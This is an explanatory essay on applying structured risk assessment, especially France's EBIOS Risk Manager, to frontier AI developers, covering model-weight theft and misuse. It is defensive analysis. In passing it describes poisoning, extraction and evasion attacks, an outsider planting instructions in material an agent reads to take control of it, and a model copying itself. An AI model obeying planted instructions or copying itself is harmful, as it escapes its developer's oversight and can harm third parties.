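# Structured risk assessment of frontier AI models, and the harms it struggles to bound

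## What a structured risk assessment is and what makes a harm hard to bound

A structured risk assessment is a procedure for examining possible harm before it occurs. Assessors ask in a fixed order what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, how bad it would be and how likely it is, and they record the answers to inform decisions about what to do. Finance, aviation and nuclear power have long used such assessments. Developers of the most capable AI models, and the authorities that write rules for them, adopted them much later. Signatories of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) now accept that assessing the most serious risks is "a multi-step process" that includes testing the model throughout its life.

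Two harms make the transfer difficult. An intruder may steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and an outsider may misuse a model that its developer has released. It is not easy in either case to say how bad the worst outcome would be or how often to expect it.

### The stages, from a café to ISO 31000

A café owner with a deep fryer can do a structured risk assessment in an afternoon. She lists what could go wrong, such as the oil catching fire or a cook burning a hand. For the fire, she works out the possible causes (a broken thermostat, a cook who walks off), the probable damage and the odds. Her insurer can help with this, having seen thousands of kitchens. She then compares the result with the level of risk she had already decided to accept. She can live with an occasional burnt finger but not a gutted kitchen, so she fits a cut-off switch, hangs up a fire blanket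 and buys insurance, or she stops selling chips.

ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), asks organisations to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks. In BSI's *Risk management* (2018), the British edition, "risk assessment" covers only the first three stages, and treatment is a separate step. An organisation sets its criteria at the start but should keep reviewing them. In practice it goes through the stages more than once, since a new safeguard can bring new risks. ISO's web page for the standard, *Risk management* (2018), presents it as guidance, so no company can be certified as complying with it. ISO confirmed the standard in 2023 and now lists it for revision.

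The analysis usually ends in two ratings. *Severity* is how bad the consequences would be, on a stated scale. *Likelihood* is how probable or feasible the event is, and it may come from measurement or from judgement, as a number or in words; the definition in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), an unaltered adoption of ISO's vocabulary standard, leaves room for all of these. A *risk matrix* crosses the two scales in a table, typically with three to five steps each, and attaches a priority to every cell. The café owner might put her fire at severity four and likelihood two, in a cell that she has marked "treat before opening". (The steps are only ranks, so sums done with them can mislead.)

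The risk left over after the switch and the blanket is the *residual risk*. The *risk owner*, the person or body with the accountability and authority to manage the risk, decides whether to accept it. ISO adds in a note that residual risk can contain risk that nobody has identified, so an owner who accepts it may be accepting more than the assessors wrote down.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and deals with risks that an organisation faces, including good effects. ISO's vocabulary has no entry for "severity", but safety engineers use a narrower definition of risk that depends on it: the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts the stages of ISO 31000 but gives priority to the safety definition, which comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51. The choice of definition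 can change the score. If somebody steals a model, the developer's own loss is largely commercial and roughly limited by the value of the company. The assessment includes harm to strangers whom the thief later attacks only if the assessors count people outside the firm.

Evaluation may be the hardest stage for AI. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues note in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) that engineers in a mature field can sometimes look up an approved threshold in a technical standard. General-purpose AI has no such thresholds, and deciding what is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement. They argue, in the context of the EU AI Act, that neither the developer's safety team nor its managers should make the moral part of that decision alone.

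### Two senses of "risk source"

The term "risk source" has two meanings in this field. The broad one, used in ISO's standards, is any element that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk, such as a broken thermostat or a distracted cook. Gipiškis and colleagues use this sense in a long catalogue of what can go wrong with general-purpose AI, which counts poor quality control over training data as a risk source. The EU Code uses the term in the same way. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the Code requires providers to examine a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up) and its affordances, roughly what its surroundings allow it to do.

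EBIOS Risk Manager, a five-workshop method from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, focuses on attackers. The second workshop in ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024) is titled "Sources de risque", by which it means people or groups with a purpose. The translation of an earlier edition, ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), uses "risk origin" instead, which avoids the clash. CREOGN, a research centre of the French Gendarmerie, describes a source of risks as something that exploits weaknesses in IT tools, pursues an objective and damages the information or processes that the victim needs to protect. On this reading, the café's fryer has no risk source unless someone intends to start a fire.

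For weight theft, a risk source in the EBIOS sense might be a foreign intelligence service or a bribed employee. Risk sources in the ISO sense would also include a badly configured server and the fact that weights are easy to copy. A model that does damage without an attacker has risk sources only in the ISO sense.

### Frontier models, weights and deployment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model with capabilities at or near the highest yet reached. British and American regulators tend to use that term, while the EU AI Act refers to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", where systemic risk means large-scale risk to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the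 chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU Code write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its duties, and that they doubted the threshold would keep identifying the right models.

Training produces the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware and can also alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. *Deployment* means putting the model into use. Developers often keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over a network, so they can filter and limit requests and close accounts. Some developers publish the weights instead.

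Gipiškis and colleagues distinguish the model from the system built around it, using the example of ChatGPT, which combines a model with a separate content filter. The distinction matters for theft because someone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter.

### Koessler and Schuett's review

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) was an early attempt to apply risk assessment methods from older industries to AI. It focused on companies with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. AGI is AI that does as well as people or better on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, started with the assessment techniques listed in the standard IEC 31010:2019 and added others they found in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological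 laboratories. This gave them more than 100 techniques, although IEC 31010 already contained most of the popular ones.

Koessler and Schuett narrowed the list using four criteria. A technique had to apply to harm to society as well as to a business, and it had to account for events with low probability and very high impact. They also dropped techniques for keeping staff reliable at routine tasks, because they saw no routine task at these companies that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. Finally, they dropped many techniques for hardware reliability, and said that both groups might deserve another look later. Excluding routine tasks already looks doubtful for weight theft, because granting and revoking access to the machines that hold the weights is routine work, and one careless grant could allow a theft.

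From the remaining techniques, they chose ten, preferring those that can handle complex interactions between events, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and provide some information about future developments. They leaned towards qualitative methods because it is hard to put probabilities on AI catastrophes, but held that analysts should at least attempt numerical estimates.

| Stage | Technique | What the assessors do | Advice to companies |
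|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Combine driving forces into possible futures and search each one for risks | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Start from a bad event and ask "why?" back through its causes | Recommended |
| Identification | Typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draw how events influence one another, feedback loops included | Recommended |
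| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collect experts' forecasts and reasons, share them without names, and let the experts revise, usually over two to four rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how likely each event is by itself and given each of the others, then compute scenarios | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Place an event in the middle, causes to the left, consequences to the right, and safeguards on both sides | Recommended |
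| Analysis | System-theoretic process analysis | Map who or what controls each part of a system and ask how each control action could turn out unsafe | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Checklists | Answer standard questions before a recurring decision | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Rate consequence and likelihood and read off a priority | Strongly recommended |

Two of their worked examples involve harms close to those at issue here. For scenario analysis, they imagine a meeting at which staff list worst cases, including a leaked model, then think through what would follow and draw up an emergency plan. For the bow tie, they use the example of users who get around the limits on how many requests they may send. The causes include extra accounts and stolen access keys, which authentication is meant to guard against. One consequence is that users train other models on the outputs.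 To limit this, the company has automated alerts, human review and the power to suspend accounts. Both exercises would give a company a better list of things to do, but neither produces a figure for how bad a leak or a misuse could become.

Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that evidence for the techniques is uneven. On near-term questions, the Delphi technique usually beats both the average of individual judgements and unstructured group discussion. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year forecast about the mental health profession in the United States, in which participants correctly judged whether a scenario would occur in 14 of 18 cases. They found no empirical study of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis, and they warn that its simulations concentrate on the most likely outcomes and may neglect extreme ones. These findings don't show how well an expert panel would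 assess an event without precedent.

They concluded that the ten techniques would not be enough and that companies must also test models for dangerous capabilities. They left out established techniques from information security, such as red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, although information security is the field with the most direct experience of theft. Nearly three years later, Ziosi and colleagues still found the application of established risk management to frontier AI "comparatively limited". They add that most standards written for AI date from before frontier models and address narrower systems.

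### Four reasons why a harm resists an upper limit

The café fire is easy to bound because the building has a price, only a few people are near the fryer, insurers count kitchen fires every year, and the fire brigade puts the fire out. A harm is hard to bound when nobody can defend an upper limit on its severity, the number of actors who could cause it, its duration or its probability. Four circumstances can cause this. Each can occur without the others, so it makes sense to consider them separately.

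The loss of a model's weights to theft may be irreversible. Irreversibility alone doesn't make a harm large, but it removes the limit on how long the harm lasts. A developer cannot usefully recover copied weights, because the thief still has them. Koessler and Schuett, in another of their bow tie diagrams, list uncertainty about whether anyone has found all the copies as one consequence of a model copying itself. The same uncertainty follows a theft, and it leaves almost no safeguards to put on the right-hand side of the diagram, which is for measures taken after the event.

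A harm is also harder to bound when almost anyone could cause it. Almost anyone can try to deface a website, but the owner restores the page the same day. Anyone who can get an account can try to misuse a deployed model, and the damage is not as easy to repair. The developer cannot list in advance who these people will be or what they will want, so an assessment that begins with a list of attackers will be incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues judge that frameworks for anticipating misuse "remain immature", particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on how a user phrases a request and which tools and other software the model can reach. They write that most organisations do not systematically enumerate misuse scenarios.

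A harm can also be hard to bound because there may be no record of how often it happens. A new type of rocket has no record before its first flight either, but the size of the crew and the surroundings of the launch site set some limit to the loss. Small-scale misuse of AI, such as disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks, has a record, but catastrophic misuse does not. Koessler and Schuett write that AI catastrophes "have never happened before and most likely will not happen twice". ISO 31000 briefly acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify and advises combining several techniques. Koessler and Schuett go further and suggest that a company replace likelihood in the matrix with vulnerability, meaning how weak its safeguards are. A company can inspect its safeguards, but doing so only helps it prioritize risks, not estimate their probability.

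The worst case may also have no clear ceiling. One example is a terrorist releasing a novel pathogen made with a model's help. Nobody can name the largest possible epidemic even for natural ones, which have a long record and no one causing them deliberately. Koessler and Schuett propose adding "global" as the top level of the severity scale for such outcomes, but that level has no upper limit, so a hundred million deaths and the end of humanity would get the same rating. Numerical estimates have a similar problem. Suppose an analyst calculates the total expected loss as $\sum_i p_i c_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $c_i$ is the loss it would cause. If she can state only a minimum loss for the worst outcome, then the total is also only a minimum, however carefully she has estimated everything else.

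Weight theft and misuse are connected, since a stolen model can end up with people whom the developer cannot see or cut off, but they call for different measures. When someone misuses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can suspend the account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. After a theft, the developer loses most of these options, and nearly everything depends on what it did beforehand. A risk assessment method may work for one harm and fail for the other, so anyone who proposes a method for frontier models should explain how it deals with both.

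## The EBIOS Risk Manager method and its five workshops

EBIOS Risk Manager is a method for assessing and treating risks to digital systems. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI publishes it with the support of Club EBIOS, an association of experts and organisations that has worked on French risk-management guidance since 2003. Organisations of any size can use it for systems they already run or are still designing. One use is *security accreditation*, in which an authority confirms that a system is secure enough and accepts the remaining risks.

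Over five workshops, a team works out what it has to protect, who might attack it and why, which suppliers or partners an attacker might go through, how the attack would work technically, and what to do about it. ANSSI illustrates all five with an invented biotechnology firm that makes vaccines and has weak digital security.

### From EBIOS 2010 to the 2024 edition

EBIOS Risk Manager replaced an older method, EBIOS 2010. Its first edition came out in 2018, an English translation followed in 2019, and the current French edition, version 1.5, dates from September 2024. ANSSI, which publishes the method, writes that the 2024 changes draw on its own experience and that of practitioners. One aim was to align the method fully with ISO/IEC 27005:2022, the international guidance on managing information security risks, and ANSSI now states that the method conforms to it.

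Some of the changes are to vocabulary, such as renaming the "security continuous improvement plan" the "risk treatment plan". The glossary also gives ISO equivalents. A feared event in EBIOS is a "consequence" in ISO/IEC 27005, and a business asset is a "primary asset". The 2019 translation calls a risk source a "risk origin". In ISO 31000's terms, workshops 2 to 4 make up the risk assessment, although the team gives its first severity ratings in workshop 1.

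The method has also changed in substance since the 2019 edition. The team can now halt the study after workshop 1 if it finds basic security too poor, and it can add accidental risks to the final risk map. Workshop 5 has a new monitoring step, with events that trigger an early update.

| Workshop | Who takes part | Suggested length | What the team has at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope and security baseline | Top management, business teams, head of information security, IT department | One to three half-days | Feared events with severities; gaps in basic security |
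| 2. Risk sources | Top management (at least for the last step), business teams, head of information security, perhaps a threat analyst | Two hours to one day | Priority pairs of risk source and target objective |
| 3. Strategic scenarios | Business teams, system architects, head of information security, people who know the supplier contracts, perhaps a cybersecurity specialist | One to three half-days | Map of critical suppliers and partners; attack paths with severities |
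| 4. Operational scenarios | Head of information security, IT department, perhaps a cybersecurity specialist | One to three half-days | Technical attack sequences with likelihoods |
| 5. Risk treatment | As in workshop 1 | Two to four half-days | Treatment plan; residual risks; arrangements for monitoring |

The suggested meeting lengths add up to about three to seven and a half days, not counting preparation and writing up. Top management helps rate severity and decide on treatment, but only the technical staff rate likelihood.

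### Workshop 1: what to protect and how bad a breach would be

The team first agrees on the purpose of the study, who does what, and when later reviews will take place. At this stage it must also name the person who will accept the residual risks at the end, so that person takes on the job before anyone knows what the risks are.

The team next identifies the *business assets*, the information and processes that matter most to the organisation's mission. ANSSI suggests listing only 5 to 10, because assets left off the list can still benefit from the protection given to others. For each business asset, the team lists perhaps one to three *supporting assets* that it depends on, such as servers, buildings or staff. The vaccine company's three business assets are research and development, manufacturing, and the information it uses for traceability and quality control. Its own servers hold all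 of its research data, and servers at outside laboratories also hold some of it.

The team finds the feared events by asking what harm would follow if each business asset became unavailable, if someone altered it, if its secrets got out, or if nobody could trace what had happened to it. It takes the organisation's point of view and doesn't imagine an attacker. One of the vaccine company's seven feared events is a leak of its research information, which would affect its finances and governance. The team gives this a severity of 3, and gives a 4 to an interruption of vaccine production or distribution lasting more than a week at the peak of an epidemic.

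The main guide's severity scale has four levels, G1 to G4, which mostly measure how well the company would survive. A fifth level, for consequences beyond the organisation, appears only in the supplement of method sheets that ANSSI published in English in 2019. The supplement's scale is as follows.

| Level | Effect on the organisation | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| G1, minor | Operations and performance don't suffer; the organisation copes easily, at some cost to its margins | None on the safety of people or property |
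| G2, significant | Performance suffers; the organisation copes despite a few difficulties | None on the safety of people or property |
| G3, serious | Performance suffers badly; the organisation recovers with serious difficulty | Possibly significant for safety; none on the wider sector or the state |
| G4, critical | The organisation can't carry out some or all of its activity and will probably not survive | Possibly serious for safety; slight and temporary for the wider sector or the state |
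| G5, catastrophic | Not part of the definition | Heavy and perhaps lasting damage to one or more sectors, a state that struggles to perform a vital function, or critical effects on safety such as a health crisis |

ANSSI recommends five levels when an organisation needs to measure major crises that reach beyond it, and four otherwise. It also advises using the organisation's existing scale, if it has one. The vaccine company uses four levels, which is a little surprising because one of the attacks it studies is the sabotage of a national vaccination campaign, and the supplement lists "major health" crises among its examples of when to use five. On the four-level scale, that attack gets the same top score as an event that only bankrupts the firm. A fifth level, G5, would separate the two, but like the "global" level that Koessler and Schuett proposed, it has no upper limit.

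The last task in workshop 1 is the *security baseline*, the rules that the organisation should be following anyway. They come from good-practice guides, standards, regulations, customers' requirements and the organisation's own policies. The team marks each set of rules as applied, partly applied or not applied, and explains the gaps. At the vaccine company, the gaps include an administrator account that doesn't belong to any named person and a backup policy that a working group is still writing. This review takes up a large part of the study.

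### Workshop 2: who would attack, and what for

In workshop 2, the team identifies who might want to harm the missions and business assets from workshop 1. It pairs each risk source with a target objective, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve. One source can appear in several pairs. At the vaccine company, activists appear in two, because they might sabotage a vaccination campaign or publish footage of animal tests.

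ANSSI's method sheet *Identifier et caractériser les sources de risque* lists nine attacker profiles as a starting point: states, criminal organisations, terrorists, competitors, activists, specialised hacking groups, amateurs, current or former employees, and opportunists who stumble on a weakness. It also lists six kinds of objective: espionage, covert positioning for a later attack, influence, sabotage, financial gain, and challenge or amusement.

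The team then rates how relevant each pair is, from the attacker's motivation, resources and recent activity. If it knows too little about activity, it can use a grid of motivation against resources. In this grid, an attacker with the weakest resources never rates above medium, however strong the motivation. Resources include skill, and ANSSI points out that an attacker can get skill from a specialised outfit, so the team should count what an attacker could hire as well as what he knows. (The same would go for an AI model that supplied the missing skill.)

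Three to six pairs are usually enough, and ANSSI advises choosing pairs that differ from one another. The vaccine company considers four and keeps two. It rates a competitor who wants to steal research as highly relevant, because the company has just announced that it is close to finishing a vaccine that its rivals are racing to develop. It rates the activists who want to sabotage the campaign as moderately relevant. It sets aside the animal-testing activists and a cybercriminal who threatens to tamper with vaccines for ransom.

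Before moving on, the team checks the pairs against the feared events from workshop 1, a step ANSSI spells out in the 2024 edition. Every feared event should match a pair, and vice versa. The target objective is then given the same severity as the matching feared event. The competitor's plan to steal research matches the leak of research information, so its severity is 3.

### Workshop 3: suppliers, partners and attack paths

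An attacker who knows the target's business partners may find it easier to go through one of them. Workshop 3 therefore starts with the *ecosystem*, the partners, suppliers, clients and subsidiaries that the organisation deals with. In the supplement, ANSSI gives a formula for the threat that each one poses:

$$\text{threat level} = \frac{\text{dependency} \times \text{penetration}}{\text{cyber maturity} \times \text{trust}}$$

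All four terms run from 1 to 4. Dependency is how much the organisation needs the partner, and penetration is how far the partner can get into its systems. Cyber maturity is how well the partner manages its own security, and trust is how far its intentions agree with the organisation's. The vaccine company's IT provider scores 3 for dependency, 4 for penetration, 2 for maturity and 2 for trust, which gives

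$$\frac{3 \times 4}{2 \times 2} = 3.$$

This is above the company's chosen danger threshold of 2.5. The outside laboratories score 2.25 and the equipment suppliers 2, which is enough for the team to treat them as critical along with the IT provider.

In the 2024 edition, ANSSI stresses that the score measures how well an attacker could exploit the relationship, so a high score doesn't mean that the partner is hostile. An honest but careless supplier can still give an attacker a way in, and the supplement lets the team drop trust from the formula in such a case. Organisations often set the thresholds after the scoring. One suggested fallback is to place the top 10% of partners in the danger zone, so some partner ends up there however safe they all are. The scores are not binding. Two other groups, universities and chemical suppliers, scored above the threshold for closer control, but the project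 manager left them out after talking to the head of information security.

The team can now write its strategic scenarios, which show the routes a risk source might take to its objective. One to three routes, or *attack paths*, are generally enough for each pair. The vaccine company finds three for the competitor, who could break directly into the research system, steal the part of the research the laboratories hold, or get in through the IT provider. The whole scenario has a severity of 3.

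The workshop ends with measures to reduce the threat from critical partners. A security audit required by contract and a follow-up plan should raise the IT provider's maturity from 2 to 3 and so lower its threat level from 3 to 2. ANSSI warns against counting this improvement before the measure is in place, because doing so would understate the present risk.

### Workshop 4: the technical steps and their likelihood

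In workshop 4, the team works out how an attacker would follow each path. The result is an operational scenario, often drawn as a graph of small steps that ANSSI calls elementary actions. These steps fall into four phases: learning about the target, getting in, finding the data, and exploiting it. For the direct path to the research system, the team considers attacks through a booby-trapped website or email, a bribed researcher, or a bribed cleaner who plugs a rigged USB stick into a research computer.

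The main guide has four levels of likelihood, and the supplement adds a lower level, V0. The right-hand column shows the supplement's rough percentages for scoring a single step.

| Level | Will the attacker reach the objective? | Chance of success for one step |
|---|---|---|
| V0, unlikely | Very little chance | Under 3% |
| V1, rather unlikely | Little chance | Under 20% |
| V2, likely | Could do so | Over 20% |
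| V3, very likely | Probably | Over 60% |
| V4, nearly certain | Almost certainly | Over 90% |

The English labels can mislead. "Likely" translates *vraisemblable*, which is nearer to "plausible", and an attacker at this level may still fail more often than not. ANSSI also warns that likelihood is not a prediction. It rates the attacker's chance of success if they try this method, not the chance that they will try it. The relevance rating in workshop 2 is the main measure of the attacker's interest. V4 therefore doesn't mean "nearly certain to happen", and the scale doesn't give an expected number of attacks per year.

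The team can rate a scenario directly, or it can score each step and combine the scores. For the second approach, the supplement has a rule that works along the graph from left to right:

$$C_n = \min\{P_n,\ \max(C_{n-1})\}$$

Here $P_n$ is the score for step $n$ alone, and $C_n$ is the running score once the attacker has completed that step. When several routes lead to the same step, the inner maximum takes the highest-scoring one. The outer minimum limits a route's score to that of its lowest-scoring step. In the vaccine company's graph, the website-or-email route contains steps scored 3 and 4, so it scores 3. The other two routes score lower, so the direct path as a whole is V3.

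A more detailed version of the method also scores each step's technical difficulty. When ANSSI applies it to the same graph, the result drops to V2, because the route with the best chance of success is also the hardest. So the choice of scoring method can move a risk by one level even if the attacker and the defences stay the same.

The simple rule also exaggerates the danger of long chains. If an attack has ten independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, every step scores 3 and so does the chain, yet the chance of completing all ten is $0.7^{10}$, or just under 3%. ANSSI acknowledges the problem and suggests taking off one level for chains of about ten steps, which still leaves a 2. The rule can also understate the danger. An attacker who can try five independent routes, each with a 30% chance, will succeed about 83% of the time, but the rule counts only the best route and gives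 a 2. These errors matter little if the team only wants to know which weakness to fix first, but they would matter if someone tried to turn the levels back into percentages. ANSSI says that "probability" here does not have its mathematical meaning.

ANSSI includes no graph for the path through the IT provider. The team rates this path V4 because the provider has extensive access to the company's systems and poor security, so an attacker would need few resources to get in.

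### Workshop 5: from a risk level to a decision

The competitor's theft of research through the IT provider now has a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4. The team calls it R3 and plots it on a grid with the company's other four risks. It then checks whether it has overlooked any severe feared event from workshop 1. If it has, it can go back through workshops 2 to 4.

Each risk is classed as low, moderate or high. The organisation can accept low risks as they are and tolerate moderate risks if it monitors them. High risks are unacceptable, and the organisation must reduce them soon or give up some or all of the activity.

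For each measure, the treatment plan lists the person responsible, the likely obstacles, the cost and the deadline. The measures for R3 include a security clause in suppliers' contracts, a procedure for reporting incidents at suppliers, audits of key suppliers, and stronger protection for the research data. In ANSSI's example, the deadlines for these four measures range from 6 to 18 months. The team also records how severe and how likely it expects each risk to be after treatment.

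R3 stays high even after the planned measures. The IT provider resists them because they would force it to change how it works, and management decides to accept the risk for now. Management considers buying a stake in the provider to change its security policy from within, or finding a new provider. This seems realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that a high risk must be reduced soon or the activity stopped, since management has done neither. The classification puts pressure on whoever has to sign, but they can still accept the risk.

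### Accidents go to the baseline

The scenarios in workshops 2 to 4 cover only deliberate attacks. The security baseline in workshop 1 covers accidents, environmental events and the most common untargeted attacks. ANSSI pictures this as a pyramid, with basic security practice and compliance with regulations and standards as the two lower layers, and scenario analysis of targeted or sophisticated attacks at the top.

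The main reason is to save effort. Common problems have well-known remedies, many of them compulsory, so the team doesn't need a scenario to justify a backup or a fire alarm and can concentrate on attackers who would get past such measures. ANSSI adds that it makes little sense to study sophisticated attacks on a system that is vulnerable to the most ordinary ones, so the 2024 edition lets the team stop and repair the baseline first.

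This arrangement depends on having good rules for accidents. The team finds gaps by comparing the organisation with existing standards, so it may miss an accident that no standard covers. ANSSI partly addresses this in the 2024 edition. If the baseline review or the list of feared events reveals an accidental risk, the team can estimate its likelihood by the quick method and put it on the map with the others. But the method has no workshop for actively looking for accidents, as it does for attackers. That is probably acceptable for a hospital network, where failures are already well documented, but it is a weakness for a new kind of technology such as a frontier AI model.

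### One severity for every path

All the attack paths in a strategic scenario share one severity, because severity comes from the feared event. Only their likelihoods differ. If a competitor obtains the research, the company suffers the same loss whether the competitor attacked it directly or went through its IT provider. This keeps the work manageable, because the business teams can settle severity without knowing anything about networks, and the technical staff can concentrate on likelihood.

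The vaccine example fits the rule poorly. The laboratories hold only part of the research, but theft from them is rated 3, the same as theft of everything. The two ways of sabotaging the vaccination campaign, stopping the production line and altering the labels, are both rated 4. For both, the team assumed the worst case, an interruption of more than a week at the peak of an epidemic, but mislabelled deliveries may not take that long to sort out. Sharing a severity therefore tends to rate the milder paths as high as the worst one. That is a fairly safe error if the aim is to avoid missing something, though it can misdirect spending.

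ANSSI partly addresses this in a footnote to the 2024 edition. The agency notes that one target objective can lead to feared events of different severities, so a team that describes its risks by operational scenario should check that each path has the severity of the asset it reaches. This helps when the paths end at different assets, but not when they end at the same asset and do different amounts of damage.

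### Reviews every three years and every year

An EBIOS study has two review cycles. In the strategic cycle, the team revisits the whole study, especially the strategic scenarios. In the operational cycle, it revisits the operational scenarios to account for recent incidents, newly discovered weaknesses and changes in how attackers work. For the accreditation of an information system, ANSSI says the strategic cycle usually lasts three years and the operational cycle one year. The team chooses its own cycle lengths in workshop 1 to suit the project and any legal requirements.

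The split makes sense for most organisations. A vaccine maker will probably still be making vaccines in three years, with much the same rivals, while the software flaws that let an intruder in may change within weeks. Repeating all five workshops every year would take up managers' time just to confirm that the mission hasn't changed. Within a study, ANSSI likewise advises going back and forth between workshops 3 and 4 no more than twice.

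ANSSI tells organisations to update the study before the next scheduled review if a new threat emerges or if the system or its ecosystem changes significantly. The 2024 edition adds that different departments can watch for different triggers, with lawyers following new regulations and the IT department following new vulnerabilities. A steering committee also meets every six months while the organisation is building up its security, and every twelve months after that. An organisation whose main product changes several times a year, as an AI developer's may, would have to rely on these triggers far more than on the three-year cycle, and it would have to decide in advance how large a change requires an update.

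## EBIOS applied to a company that builds frontier models

Much of EBIOS should apply without change to a company that trains frontier models, because such a company runs servers, employs people and depends on suppliers. But no developer or public agency seems to have published a complete EBIOS study of one. Two French projects come close. Campus Cyber's *Studio Récap'* announces a document called *Applying EBIOS RM to an IA system* ("IA" is the French abbreviation for AI). In *Methodological tools for artificial intelligence (AI)*, Grall offers a risk-management method with a case study, and concedes that the method "may appear as focused on EBIOS only". Neither project's page mentions a frontier developer.

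The closest official work is an analysis that ANSSI published in February 2025. It covers AI systems of every kind, so the rest of this section uses a fictional developer as its example.

### ANSSI's 2025 analysis of cyber risks to AI

ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) is a short joint analysis for the AI Action Summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February that year. The French version, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), lists five French contributors: the data protection authority CNIL, the computing research institute INRIA, the national testing laboratory LNE, the digital regulation office PEReN and the military AI agency AMIAD. Nineteen foreign bodies from 18 countries co-signed the English version, including the British, German, Indian and South Korean agencies, but no American one.

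The analysis covers attacks on AI systems, meaning software that relies on a model trained on data, from a hospital's image classifier to a frontier model. ANSSI sorts the attacks specific to AI into three families. *Poisoning* alters the training data or the model so that it responds wrongly. *Extraction* recovers confidential material, such as the training data or the model's parameters. *Evasion* alters an input so that the system malfunctions. The agency then sets out five scenarios, most of which also involve ordinary weaknesses in servers, suppliers and staff. The last column below applies the analysis to frontier developers, which ANSSI doesn't attempt.

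| Scenario | What goes wrong | Example at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosting or management infrastructure | An attacker exploits common technical, organisational or human weaknesses | Theft of the weights |
| Supply chain attack | An attacker goes through a supplier of software libraries, trained models or services | A corrupted library in the training pipeline |
| Movement through connected systems | An attacker uses the AI system's connections, for instance by planting instructions in material that it reads | An outsider takes control of an AI agent |
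| Human and organisational failures | Staff rely too much on AI, use unapproved tools or can no longer work without it | Engineers stop checking what agents do |
| Malfunctioning responses | An attacker corrupts a database used for training | Every customer receives a faulty model |

ANSSI calls the hosting infrastructure a "plausible and critical attack vector" and notes that corrupting training data takes significant effort. It doesn't otherwise rate the scenarios, and it doesn't pair them with particular attackers and objectives. A team could use the analysis to prepare an EBIOS study, mainly for the security baseline and the list of suppliers, but would still have to do most of workshops 2 to 5 itself.

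The recommendations are mostly sensible and routine. Organisations should adjust a system's autonomy to the risk, have people approve its actions where necessary, map its suppliers, remove connections it doesn't need, monitor it continuously and train staff, including executives. One checklist item differs between versions. ANSSI advises organisations to "limit" the use of AI to automate critical actions on other information systems, while the summary in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence through a cyber risk-based approach* uses the word "prohibiting". A developer that sells agents could work within a limit, but a prohibition would rule out part of its product.

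ANSSI acknowledges that AI lowers the expertise an attack requires and allows attacks on a larger scale, but it treats misuse as out of scope and leaves it to other publications. In one of these, the French government's incident-response team reported no confirmed case of an attacker exploiting a previously unknown software flaw that a generative model had found, and judged that finding such flaws still depended on human skill (CERT-FR, 2026). More capable models have since made that assessment out of date.

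Harm to people outside the organisation is also largely missing from the checklist. It includes questions about whether a model is "of significant value to my organisation" and whether a malfunction could endanger the organisation, but none about how a thief could use the model to harm other people. Frontier developers need such a question, though most users of AI don't.

### Workshop 1: five assets and three feared events

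Tarn is a fictional company that trains a frontier model, keeps the weights on servers rented from a cloud provider and sells access over a network. Its staff and customers also use *agents*, which are versions of the model that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. This illustrative study describes the stages of an attack but no techniques, and all its ratings are fictional.

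Tarn's chief executive agrees at the start to sign off on the residual risks. The team then picks five business assets, the minimum ANSSI suggests.

| Business asset | Supporting assets | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Storage servers, servers that answer requests, staff with access | Confidentiality |
| Training pipeline | Computing cluster, training data, software libraries | Integrity |
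| Public service and its safeguards | Customer accounts, content filters, network connections | Integrity and availability |
| Monitoring records | Log servers, the staff who review them | Traceability |
| Research secrets | Code, internal documents, researchers | Confidentiality |

The weights need more care than the vaccine company's research data because Tarn has to put a copy on every server cluster that answers customers' requests, so the number of places to protect grows with sales. To keep to the suggested one to three supporting assets, the team must group the servers by type.

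One feared event is that someone copies the weights, which is a breach of confidentiality. Misuse is harder to classify, because nobody breaks into Tarn and the service works as its engineers built it. But ANSSI includes "function creep of a service" among its examples of a breach of integrity. A customer who turns a general assistant into a tool for attacking hospitals has changed what the service is for, even if no file has changed. Misuse therefore belongs in the study from the first workshop, under an existing category.

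"Attacks on third parties" could mean anything from a spam message to a blackout, so Tarn needs a threshold. ANSSI recommends setting one for service interruptions, such as more than two hours. Tarn does the same for misuse, counting only attacks that shut down hospitals or another essential service across a region. It leaves spam and petty fraud to the security baseline because they are common and have known remedies.

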